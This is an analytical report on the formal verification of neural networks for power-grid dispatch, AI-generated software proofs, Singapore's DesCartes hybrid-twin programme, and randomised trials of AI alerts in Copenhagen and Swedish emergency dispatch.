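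The program α,β-CROWN combines all three methods and runs on graphics processors. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, compared it with Gurobi, a leading general-purpose solver, on a neural network of 1,000 units for a 300-node grid. To check all 68 plant limits in a single run, they added layers that pick out the plant with the least room to spare. Neural network units can do this because they can calculate the smaller of two numbers x and y as x − max(0, x − y).

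With the plants' normal limits, both programs found a violation, Gurobi in 35 seconds and α,β-CROWN in under six. When the researchers raised all the limits by 20%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. Proving that a network is safe is usually harder than finding a violation, because the proof has to rule out every case.

Chevalier and colleagues also tested the N-1 rule, using a grid with only four nodes and a neural network with four units. An exact solver showed that the neural network was safe at all six settings of the line limits. Bounds computed without splitting proved this at only two settings, and at the other four they could not distinguish the safe network from an unsafe one.

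### Training against the worst case

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved to the full AC problem and grids of up to 793 nodes. They also used the bounds during training to reduce the network's worst case.

The researchers tried two neural network designs. The first, a power network, predicts the output and voltage of each plant, and a conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid. The result meets demand exactly, but the program repeats its calculation until the answer settles, and bounding methods cannot handle that repetition. The researchers could therefore prove limits for plants but not for lines. The second, a voltage network, predicts the voltage at every node. Formulas then give the currents and power, so bounding methods can be applied to every limit.

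The formulas still contain products, which also need straight-line bounds. If the voltage is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the current is between 0 and 2, the standard bounds put their product between 0.9 and 1.1 when both equal 1. Narrower ranges would give tighter bounds. The size of a voltage or current, √(a² + b²), also needs straight-line bounds. One upper bound is the larger of a and b plus 0.414 times the smaller. For 3 and 4, this gives 5.24, while the exact value is 5.

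Training took 1,000 passes through 40,000 solved cases. For the first 50 passes, a voltage network learned only from its errors and from violations in the examples. The researchers then added a weighted penalty on the average proved worst case for voltages and currents. They added plant power after pass 300 because it depends on products of voltages and currents, so narrowing those ranges first helps. Halfway through training, they set half of the network's weights to zero. They used the quick fixed-line bounds during training and α,β-CROWN only for the final check.

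The table shows the results for voltage networks on the 793-node grid. The figures are in per-unit terms, where a power of 1 is conventionally 100 MW on these test grids and a voltage of 1 is the normal voltage.

| Violation | Worst in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Worst in 5,000 tests, training with bounds | Proved bound, ordinary training | Proved bound, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
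| Active power of a plant | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Reactive power of a plant | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The new training clearly made the network much easier to prove things about, but the far smaller proved bounds don't show that it became hundreds of times safer. A bound of 3,820 corresponds to 382,000 MW, about 29 times the total demand on that grid. Giraud and colleagues explain that the bounds for networks with ordinary training become so large because the straight-line approximations are very loose and the search runs out of time. In the tests, the worst active power violation hardly changed and the other two grew. The new network's true worst case might also be smaller, but an upper bound alone can't show that. It would help to publish the worst violation that a thorough search found for each network.

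When the researchers narrowed the demand range in another experiment, the bounds for power networks fell almost to zero, with at most 5% of the original violation remaining. The bounds for voltage networks stayed large even when demand could hardly vary, which also suggests that most of what remains is slack in the calculation.

Training with bounds eliminated every possible line violation on the 57-node grid. For power networks, the bound on plant voltage fell to 0.1 or less on all four grids, and to zero on the 118-node grid. Training with bounds took 28 hours instead of 20 for the largest voltage network and added no noticeable time for power networks.

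The remaining violations are too large for a real grid. A bound of 4.66 means that the network might set a plant's output 466 MW above what the plant can produce, on a grid where the average plant supplies at most 150 MW. The voltage bound of 0.35 means that voltage might go outside the permitted range by 35% of normal voltage, while operators usually keep it within 5 or 10% of normal. The violations were also uneven, because the penalty used the average over all plants. On the 118-node grid, more than 70% of the bounds on plant power were below 0.5% of the plant's capacity, but one reached nearly 11%.

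Giraud and colleagues point out that software can hold a plant's output at its limit, so they worry more about voltages and line flows. Holding the output keeps that plant within its limit, but another plant then has to make up the missing power, so the currents on the lines will differ from those in the proof.

A similar mismatch exists even before anyone adjusts an output. The network's predicted voltages correspond to a slightly different demand from the real one. Total active power across the 793-node grid differed by only 1.3%, but errors at different nodes partly cancel in that total. At individual nodes, the average error was about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power, both larger than with ordinary training. The proof therefore limits the line currents in the predicted grid state, which will differ somewhat from the real one.

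Given these problems, a proof may not be worth having when a conventional program could check each answer as it comes. Power networks already include such a check, and they were still 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. Voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster. If the full calculation takes one second per scenario and a company wants to study 10,000 scenarios on the largest grid, the conventional solver would take almost three hours, the power network 71 seconds and the voltage network a sixth of a second. For most planning, 71 seconds is fast enough, and the company gets a real power-flow calculation for each scenario. It can send any scenario that shows a violation to the conventional solver.

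A proof matters more when software must act before a second calculation can check its output. It also indicates in advance how badly the network could fail if such a check broke down.

### What remains outside the proof

The most obvious gap in the proof is demand outside the stated range. Venzke and colleagues left out demand above 100% of the maximum because the problem then often has no solution unless some customers lose power, so the proof does not cover such emergencies. However, a monitor can easily detect out-of-range demand by comparing each demand with its permitted minimum and maximum, and can switch to the conventional solver if any is outside.

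Bad sensor data is harder to detect when it falls within the permitted range. Suppose a meter reads 70 MW when the real demand is 95 MW, and both values are permitted. The network still cannot set a plant's output above the proved limit, because the proof holds for every permitted reading. But the plants will together produce 25 MW too little until the imbalance is corrected, and the real line flows will not match the calculated ones. The attack that Tjhay and colleagues ran on a grid-switching agent changed some measurements by at most 10%, so the false readings could stay within a permitted range.

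The grid model can also be wrong or out of date. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid layout, so a proof about line limits no longer applies once an operator opens a coupler, as TenneT's operators do based on recommendations from GridOptions. A utility would need a new proof for each layout, or one proof that covers them all. The large AC proofs also leave out the N-1 rule, so a neural network could satisfy every limit in the proof and still leave the grid one fault away from an overload.

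A proof about the network does not cover the program around it, which reads the meters, converts units, loads the weights and sends commands to the plants. If that program sends a value in kilowatts where a plant expects megawatts, the proof is still valid but the command is wrong by a factor of a thousand. The same methods could in principle prove the surrounding program correct, but until recently this took too much labour to be practical for most software.

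### Proofs that AI writes

The standard example of verified software is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code whose proof took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how quickly the effort required is falling. Working with the startup Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

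The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the researchers turned 239 of these tests into formal statements, and that Claude proved no input under 64 MB could cause a crash. The proofs cover every input below that size, just as the proof in the power plant example covers every demand instead of a tested sample. They are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

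A small program called a proof checker tests every step in those 180 million lines and rejects any that does not follow, so nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an unusually good task for language models, since a made-up step fails the check and the model has to try again. Bounds on neural networks don't yet benefit from this kind of checking to the same degree, and an engineer who relies on a result from α,β-CROWN or Gurobi has to trust a large and complicated program.

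These proofs assume a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a checked proof that covers everything a complete x86 program does when it runs under Linux. The project combined AI models with expert guidance. Both teams worked on compiled code, so the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, cannot introduce errors after the proof.

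A utility could use such methods on the program around its neural network. It would need to prove much more than that the program never crashes, because a program that never crashes can still send a plant the wrong number. AI has begun to prove stronger properties like this. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, matches its published specification.

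Making proofs easier to write will probably help less with the neural network itself. The main obstacle there is computing time, because finding a network's exact worst case can mean searching a huge number of on-off combinations. AI could still help by inventing better bounding methods.

When proofs are easy to produce, the most likely mistake is proving the wrong statement. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that such systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give examples of how this happens in *The proof is in the spec*, though they work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in experts being needed. In one benchmark, AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing software that were almost perfect in syntax but matched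 the real code's behaviour only about 46% of the time.

In another example, researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The tool wrote a formal version in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The same thing could happen with a power grid. If somebody swapped the two ends of the demand range, so that every demand had to be above 100% and below 60% of its maximum, no demand would qualify. A solver could then correctly report, for any neural network, that no permitted demand violates any limit. Asking the solver for one permitted demand would expose this mistake. A line rating copied from the wrong season would pass that check, and only somebody who knows the line is likely to notice it.

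## Singapore's programme to combine physics models with learned ones

The neural networks in the power plant studies replaced a physical calculation, so researchers put a lot of effort into proving limits on them. Engineers can instead keep the physical model and train software only to correct its errors. DesCartes, a French-Singaporean research programme on decision-making in "critical urban systems", has worked on this form of hybrid AI since 2021.

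### Aims, money and what came of them

France's national research centre, CNRS, proposed the Descartes programme to its funder, Singapore's National Research Foundation, and runs it through a subsidiary, CNRS@CREATE. CNRS News' *Leading CNRS project on hybrid AI launched in Singapore* (2021) announced a budget of €35 million over five years, with some 30 PhD students, 50 postdoctoral researchers and more than 80 academics. The launch statement published by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, *CNRS teams up with A\*STAR, NTU and NUS*, put the budget at S$56 million and listed 18 universities and five companies. The National Research Foundation's *CREATE Symposium 2026* (2026) later gave S$30 million plus over S$16 million in contributions. The totals may differ only because they count the partners' contributions differently. Arts et Métiers' *Launch of the Descartes project* dates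 the start to 26 January 2022, so the five years are almost over.

DesCartes planned to gather its methods in one application, the Builder, and validate it on three industrial cases. The demonstrators in the table come from a session for companies advertised in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Outlook on CNRS DesCartes Program*.

| Planned case | Industrial partners | Related work made public |
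|---|---|---|
| Monitoring structures | ESI Group, CETIM Matcor | a model that estimates permanent strain, built from simulations |
| Controlling drones | Thales | a trajectory-planning demonstrator and a display for inspection pilots |
| Digital energy | EDF | a demonstrator |

The programme's flagship is now a model of the Marina Bay district, which was not one of the three cases. The National Research Foundation also lists four projects with Singaporean agencies, as well as a company, Duoverse, which the programme spun out in 2024 to advance deployment. Its factsheet describes no tool that operators use on duty, and it mentions digital energy as a domain but gives no results for it. In 2021, CNRS hoped to help match electricity supply with demand and to manage traffic for delivery drones.

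### A physical model with a learned correction

A hybrid twin is a digital twin that corrects its own physics. A physical model predicts what will happen, sensors record what does happen, and a learning program fits a correction to the difference. The programme's director, Francisco Chinesta, helped set out the idea in a 2020 paper, *Virtual, Digital and Hybrid Twins*. In symbols,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)

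where x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, f is the physical model and g is the learned correction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a transformer in a city substation is x °C hotter than the surrounding air. Its load heats it by h °C an hour, and in the physical model it cools by 0.2x °C an hour, so f(x) = h − 0.2x. The temperature settles when heating and cooling balance, which at h = 10 happens at 50 °C above the air.

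The model matches the sensors at 20 °C. At 30 °C it predicts warming of 4 °C an hour, but the sensors record 3. At 40 °C it predicts 2 and they record 0. The learning program fits a straight line, g(x) = −0.1(x − 20), to the errors of 0, −1 and −2. The errors are caused by fans that speed up as the transformer warms and reach full speed at 40 °C. The data do not include the fans.

| Heating, h (°C per hour) | Physics alone settles at | With the correction | Real transformer |
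|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (ordinary load) | 35 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |
| 10 (busy evening) | 50 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C |
| 16 (neighbouring transformer fails) | 80 °C | 60 °C | 70 °C |

On ordinary days the correction removes the whole error. When a neighbouring transformer fails and this one takes over its load, the correction keeps growing with temperature even though the fans can't go any faster. The physics model's forecast is then 10 °C too high, and the hybrid twin's is 10 °C too low. If the transformer's limit is 65 °C, the physics model correctly triggers an alarm but the hybrid twin doesn't. After months of accurate forecasts from the hybrid twin, the operator would have had good reason to prefer it.

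One remedy is to cap the correction at the largest value in the data, here −2, which would give the right answer of 70 °C. This works because the fans keep running. If they cut out in the heat, the real temperature would be 80 °C, and the prediction would be too low even with the capped correction.

The correction can also serve as a measurement. If the fans fail on an ordinary day, the value of g that fits the data moves towards zero, which gives an engineer who watches it an early warning. CNRS@CREATE's *WP8*, which describes the programme's work on hybrid twins, lists this kind of predictive diagnosis among its aims. But a twin that relearns its correction every night could adjust to the failing fans and keep making accurate forecasts, so somebody has to watch the correction as well as the forecast.

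### Making the physics fast enough

The transformer can be modelled with one line of arithmetic, but modelling the wind between tall buildings or the stress in a bridge can take hours, because engineers divide the air or steel into thousands of small pieces and calculate how each affects its neighbours. A reduced-order model is fast enough for live use because it takes advantage of the pieces rarely moving independently.

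Suppose sensors measure how far a beam sags at three points, and every simulation gives (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) or some other multiple of the same shape. One number, the multiple, then describes the whole beam. For larger problems, engineers run many simulations in advance and use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few shapes which account for most of the variation. A state u with thousands of values becomes

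u ≈ ū + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + c₁₀φ₁₀

where ū is the average state, each φ is a fixed shape, and the live calculation only has to find the ten numbers c₁ to c₁₀.

The reduced model makes this saving but cannot represent anything the simulations did not contain. If a crack near one end of the beam makes it sag by (1, 2, 3), the closest multiple of the old shape is about (1.3, 2.7, 1.3). The model therefore shows a beam that sags slightly more than usual. It does not show the damage at the end, where the real sag is more than twice what the model shows. An engineer can detect this by comparing the reconstructed shape with the raw measurements, if there is a sensor near the crack.

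### DesCartes Builder

Engineers usually assemble such models with custom code. *DESCARTES BUILDER* (De Conto, Genest and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that lets them draw a diagram of connected boxes instead. A Coder box learns how to compress data, a Trainer box learns to predict one quantity from another, and a Processor box applies a function that another box has learned or that the library already contains. The connections carry learned functions as well as data, so a user can train a model in one part of the diagram and reuse it in another. The program then generates code, trains the models and displays the results.

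The paper's demonstration estimates plastic strain, the permanent deformation that remains in a material after a load has gone. Nobody can currently measure this in a structure without damaging it, but high-resolution photographs can show how far the surface has moved. A collaborator supplied detailed simulations of a structure that give both quantities for different material strengths and thicknesses. Each simulation takes about an hour. The team built the fast model in these steps:

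1. Two Coders learn to compress the surface movement and the strain, each from more than 1,000 values to about ten.
2. Two Processors apply that compression to the simulated cases.
3. A Trainer fits a neural network that predicts the ten strain numbers from the ten movement numbers.
4. A scoring box compares the network's predictions with the simulated strain.

In the resulting chart, the points lie close to the line of perfect prediction. This is very weak evidence, because the team scored the network on the same cases it had trained on, which it could have memorised. De Conto and colleagues say that they did this for illustration and that practical use may need a more robust evaluation. The score also compares predicted and simulated strain in compressed form, so any detail lost in compression doesn't count as an error. A fairer test, which would need no new simulations, would hold back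 a fifth of the existing ones from training, expand the predictions to the full 1,000 values and compare them with the originals.

A perfect score there would show only that the network imitates the simulator. The demonstration includes no photographs or sensor readings from a real structure, so it does not include a learned correction of the physics. De Conto and colleagues call the result a prototype, as distinct from an "instance", which engineers adapt to one structure with its own sensor history. The Builder is meant to support both, but the paper demonstrates only the prototype.

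Compressed strain and compressed movement are both short lists of numbers, so ordinary software could accept one in place of the other and produce a plausible but meaningless answer. The Builder tracks what each list represents and warns the user about a wrong connection before anything runs, though the user can override the warning. The check would not catch data from the wrong bridge. The intended users are engineers with little programming experience, and the paper reports no trial with them.

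### Wind and gas around Marina Bay

In a chemical incident, the Marina Bay twin can identify the source, predict how the pollutant will spread and recommend evacuation routes, according to the National Research Foundation. Speed is essential for identifying the source. Software can do this by simulating a release from each possible location and finding which simulation best matches the gas sensor readings. With 200 possible locations, simulations that take an hour each would need more than eight days on one computer, while a reduced model that takes a second for each would need just over three minutes.

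The National Research Foundation describes this use as "validated with HTX", the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's police, civil defence and other security services. The Foundation gives no accuracy figures. The agreement behind the work dates from 4 February 2025. HTX was to install a lidar, which measures wind with laser light, and compare its readings with the simulated wind (Lim, 2025, *HTX joins hands with CNRS@CREATE to enhance public safety with AI*). It was also to supply practical scenarios for testing the wind map (French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, *CNRS@CREATE-HTX Research Partnership Advances Hybrid AI and Real-Time Modeling*).

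Comparing the wind model with independent lidar measurements is a good test, and gives much stronger evidence than the Builder's chart. But forecasting the wind is only the first step in choosing an evacuation route. If the wind direction is wrong by 10 degrees, the predicted centre of a plume one kilometre away is off by about 176 metres, which can easily put it on the wrong street. A wind model with a small average error can therefore still lead to bad advice about where to walk. Releasing a harmless tracer gas and measuring where it goes would test the forecast of the spread directly.

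The season of the measurements also matters, because Singapore's wind comes mainly from the north-east for part of the year and from the south for another. A correction fitted to one monsoon would be outside the range of its data in the other, like the transformer at 70 °C, so predictions would have to depend on the physical part of the model alone.

### A display for drone pilots

CNRS@CREATE's *WP4*, on the programme's human-AI research, starts from the premise that a computational model cannot fully capture how people make decisions. The team's proposals include showing users pictures of the probable results of each choice, with the uncertainty, an approach that would suit an evacuation officer well.

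The programme's best-known study, *SafeSpect* (Xu, Ooi and colleagues, 2025), presents an augmented-reality display for pilots who inspect buildings with drones. These pilots have to examine the wall through the drone's camera while keeping the drone from hitting it. The display places information over the pilot's view of the real scene and stays simple while the pilot collects images. Another view helps the pilot follow the drone's position and the mission's progress, and a safety view helps direct attention to hazards. The design is meant to reduce mental load by balancing task and safety information. DesCartes funded the study, according to NUS Computing's *Seeing Safety* (2025).

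An adaptive display leaves the flying to the pilot but partly determines what the pilot looks at. This can help a great deal when the software switches views at the right moment. When it fails to detect a hazard, the pilot sees the same tidy screen as on a safe flight. Automation bias includes missing a hazard because the software did not flag it, so a trial should include flights on which the safety view fails to appear while the drone drifts towards the wall. Average workload and inspection time would not show whether pilots still look up.

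Boonyard and Jouffrais (2025), one of whom co-leads the human-AI team, note that innovative uses of drones in firefighting have not necessarily reached real operations. Earlier research they cite found that crews value drones' live view of a fire but that concerns about trust and ease of use remain.

### Does physics make the model trustworthy?

CPS Research Group's *DesCartes* presents the programme's central argument, that combining learning with physics and reasoning reduces the need for data and makes trustworthy AI "easier to achieve". The claim about data is convincing, since the transformer's correction needed only three readings because the physical model already described how load and heat loss affect temperature. Needing little data is especially valuable for infrastructure, where records of emergencies are scarce.

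Needing less data does not make a combined model's extrapolation safer, however. A straight line through the two ordinary temperatures in the table, with no physics, also predicts 60 °C for the emergency. The physics gave no protection in that case once the correction could grow without limit.

The corrected formula can also behave in physically implausible ways. With no load, it predicts that the transformer will settle at 6.7 °C above the air temperature and stay there indefinitely without a source of heat. The error arises because g is positive below 20 °C, where there were no data. An engineer can prevent it by requiring that g never be positive, since fans only cool, but a person has to think of this rule and impose it on the learned part.

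A physical model can contribute to a guarantee if its error has a known limit. Suppose the fans' specifications show that they can remove at most 2 °C an hour. The settled temperature must then lie between (h − 2)/0.2 and h/0.2, which in the emergency is between 70 and 80 °C. The alarm should sound at any temperature in that range. A comparable calculation isn't possible with a purely learned model. But the guarantee depends on the heat-loss formula and the fans' specifications, and the learned correction does not strengthen it.

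If g is a neural network, formal verification can at least prove that it stays between −2 and 0 for every permitted temperature and load. Such proofs quickly become hard, as researchers at the programme's host institution found in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025). They tested verification on networks that classify small images, checking for each image whether any slight change to the pixels could change the network's answer. The table shows the results for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that also checked the power plant networks, with two time limits per image. An image is undecided if the verifier finds neither a proof nor a pixel change that alters the network's answer.

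| Network | Units | Images proved, 10-second limit | Images proved, 2,000-second limit | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 23% | 28% | 58% |
| Photographs | 16,634 | 34% | 42% | 20% |
| Photographs, trained for easy proofs | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Allowing 200 times as much time settled few further cases. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network was the easiest to verify. The trade-off was lower accuracy, as it classified only 29% of images correctly compared with 78% for the other photograph network, though it also had to withstand larger changes to the pixels.

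Liao and colleagues' method first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the rest, it replaces one huge search with many small ones that work out the range of each unit in turn. Each small search treats only a few units exactly, as on or off, and uses straight-line bounds for the others. The method chooses those few by solving the approximate version once and finding the units where the approximation could distort the answer most. It needed about a sixth as many on-off variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy. On the six hard networks, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58% to 8–15%, with average times of 46 to 417 seconds.

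That is a substantial improvement for learned models in general, but the study did not test a hybrid twin. A correction with two inputs, such as temperature and load, should be far easier to verify than an image classifier, but one that uses a whole wind field could be harder.

An operator also needs to know when to doubt the forecast. An engineer can explain f, because each term stands for something in the transformer, but g is only a curve that fits the errors. An operator who read "The correction is −4 °C an hour" would not learn from it that the twin's forecast depends on more cooling than the fans can provide. A more useful screen would show the forecast from physics alone, 80 °C, beside the corrected one, 60 °C, with a note that the correction comes from data that stop at 40 °C. The operator could then see that the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 65 °C limit, and send someone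 to check the fans.

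## Software that listens to emergency calls: the Copenhagen trial

An emergency dispatcher has only a caller's voice and a minute or two to decide what is wrong. Since autumn 2020, software in Copenhagen has listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to signs of cardiac arrest. Researchers at the city's emergency medical service first tested it on recordings, where it did better than dispatchers. In a later randomised trial, its alerts made no significant difference to dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest.

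### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness. A bystander can keep some blood moving until an ambulance arrives by pressing hard on the chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR). A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can teach the caller CPR over the phone. Each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, and after 15 minutes almost nobody survives, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). That paper is an assessment of the Copenhagen system by a team that included the system's lead researcher.

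The dispatcher mainly needs to know whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally. Normal breathing is hard to confirm because many patients gasp for a while after their heart stops, and callers can mistake this for breathing. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (2025) examined calls that dispatchers had classified as cardiac arrest. When the caller had answered a plain "yes" to the question about breathing, 69% of the patients were in arrest, so the dispatchers must have noticed something else.

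Dispatchers also get little practice with cardiac arrests. Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year, of which fewer than 1% concern a cardiac arrest. Each of its 65 or so dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, gets only 10 to 20 such calls a year.

### From speech to an alert

The Danish company Corti built the software from recordings of calls made in 2014. One neural network turns speech into text as the call proceeds. A second program, the classifier, estimates the probability of cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far, and updates the estimate every second. For instance, the estimate rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and rises again if they mention blue lips. If the probability passes a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's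 main screen.

The developers made the software ignore background sounds because an earlier version had raised too many false alarms. Gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, but a passing bus or a chair scraping on the floor sounds similar. The software therefore depends on words, many of them answers to the dispatcher's questions. If the dispatcher never asks whether the patient is conscious, the software may not get that information either. It also works best in Danish, while some dispatchers can follow a call in English or German.

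The software alerts dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest without giving reasons. It does not alert them when they suspect an arrest and it detects none.

### Better than dispatchers on recordings

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on 108,607 calls from 2014, always on recordings it had not trained on. It identified 84.1% of the 918 cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It was also faster, with a median time to recognition of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

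| | Software recognised the arrest | Software missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 655 | 10 |
| Dispatcher missed it | 117 | 136 |

The software recognised 117 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, which is the reason to want such a tool. But it also missed more than half of the arrests that dispatchers missed, so even a dispatcher who combined both judgements perfectly would have overlooked 136 of the 918.

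The comparison also favoured the software somewhat, because it gave its result at the end of each recording, after processing the whole conversation, including any CPR instructions from a dispatcher who had already recognised the arrest. This advantage can't fully explain its success, since it was usually faster than the dispatcher and found 117 arrests without any such hint. The study couldn't show how dispatchers would respond to an alert, and Blomberg and colleagues called for a randomised trial.

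### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software processed 169,049 live calls. When it detected a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers who saw no alert could not tell whether the system had hidden one.

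The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588, mostly because the national cardiac arrest registry showed that the patient had not had an arrest. They also excluded repeat calls and cases where somebody had started CPR before calling. That left 654 arrests that the software had correctly detected.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
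| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Calculated from the counts, the difference in recognition is 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 6.8. The alerts could therefore have had no effect, or they could have prevented up to about 70% of the misses.

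The software worked about as well on live calls as it had on recordings. It detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all live calls, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. From these figures alone, a hospital or city would have expected a clear improvement.

Getting CPR started may have been a larger problem than recognising cardiac arrest. Dispatchers in the two groups missed 54 arrests, but they recognised another 186 without starting CPR instructions. Only 25 callers could not reach the patient, which explains few of those cases. An alert is of little use to a dispatcher who has already recognised the arrest but cannot get the caller to begin CPR.

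### Why four alerts in five were false

The software was right about 97.4% of the calls that were not cardiac arrests, but most of its alerts were wrong because so few calls concern an arrest. At the trial's rates, the number is about 66 in every 10,000.

- The software detects 85% of the arrests, which gives 56 true alerts.
- It wrongly flags 2.6% of the other calls, which gives 258 false ones.

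Only 56 of the 314 alerts, or 18%, are therefore correct. If one call in ten were a cardiac arrest, the same software would be right in 78% of its alerts. The general formula, for a condition with frequency p, is

share of alerts that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of real cases the software detects and f is the share of other cases it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates even if f looks small. To be right half the time in Copenhagen, the software would have to cut its false alerts by almost four-fifths without missing any more arrests.

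The true alerts rarely identified a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, so they did little to justify the false ones. Of the 2,661 alerts hidden from dispatchers, only 32, or one in 83, concerned an arrest included in the final analysis that the dispatcher then missed. If every alert were shown, a dispatcher would see about 60 a year and could expect one of this kind roughly every 16 months.

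By the trial's figures, requiring dispatchers to act on every alert would have caught the 54 missed cardiac arrests but added 1,519 ambulance responses, or 28 per arrest. This would have increased emergency dispatches by only 2.7%, which a city with spare ambulances could reasonably accept, but in a city without them, other patients would wait longer.

### Why the alerts changed so little

False alarms may have taught dispatchers not to take the alerts seriously, particularly as they had no structured way to hear from ambulance crews whether an alert had been right. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where doctors can come to see a technically acceptable tool as poor because the condition is rare and most alerts are wrong. Exhaustion from constant alarms is unlikely in Copenhagen,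 because a dispatcher saw only about one alert every 12 days during the trial. If dispatchers did learn to discount the alerts, the share they followed should have fallen as the months passed, which the researchers could check in their data.

Late alerts are a weaker explanation. The software raised its alert after 83 seconds on average, and dispatchers who saw it recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds later. When the alert was hidden, the gap was 22 seconds. The alerts therefore came early enough to save time, but showing them to dispatchers saved almost none. One reason may be the protocol, which told dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking again about consciousness and breathing. Asking both questions and getting answers from a panicking caller can easily take 20 seconds.

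There is better evidence that dispatchers were already suspicious. They recognised 90.5% of the arrests that triggered hidden alerts, compared with 77.5% overall, because the arrests the software detects tend to be ones that people detect too. Some alerts may even have resulted from the dispatcher's suspicion, since a dispatcher who suspects an arrest asks questions that make the call sound like an arrest.

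This left little room for improvement, and the trial was too small to reliably detect the improvement that was still possible. The researchers had planned for 712 arrests on the assumption that alerts would raise recognition by ten percentage points, which is impossible from 90.5%. If alerts had prevented half of the misses, a trial of 654 arrests would have had about a two-in-three chance of producing a significant result. Confirming the observed gain of 2.6 points would take roughly 3,500 arrests, or seven years at the trial's pace.

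Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen, and prior suspicion cannot explain those misses. Without alerts, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in their group, judging by the control group's rate. Relative AI reliance, the share of their own errors that people correct when the advice is right, was therefore roughly (30 − 22)/30, or 27%, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 70%. This estimate is possible only because the trial hid half of the alerts at random. Any control room with a similar tool could do the same for a few months.

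Better training might have raised that share, and Blomberg and colleagues regret not providing more. Dispatchers had a one-hour session at one of four staff meetings, followed by a month's pilot. But no group received more training, so the trial can't show whether it would have helped. Training dispatchers to follow alerts would also lead them to act on more false ones, since four in five alerts were false.

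Most likely, several of these causes combined. Prior suspicion and the small sample are enough to explain why the overall result was not significant, while distrust of a tool that was usually wrong is the best available explanation for the 22 misses. Nobody seems to have asked the dispatchers in those calls what they thought when they saw the alert.

The researchers also left the harm from false alerts largely unmeasured, because they removed those calls from the main analysis. They calculated what would happen if dispatchers obeyed every false alert, but it would be more useful to know how many extra ambulances dispatchers actually sent when they saw one.

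### A Swedish trial with a different kind of advice

A newer trial had a more encouraging result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied dispatch in two Swedish regions when several lower-priority patients were waiting for one available ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients on a screen, and in a random half of cases the software then marked the one with the highest risk score.

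The software calculated the score from 2,367 items, mostly words in the dispatcher's notes and answers to standard questions. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, later scored worst on a standard scale. Ties also counted as correct.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct decisions |
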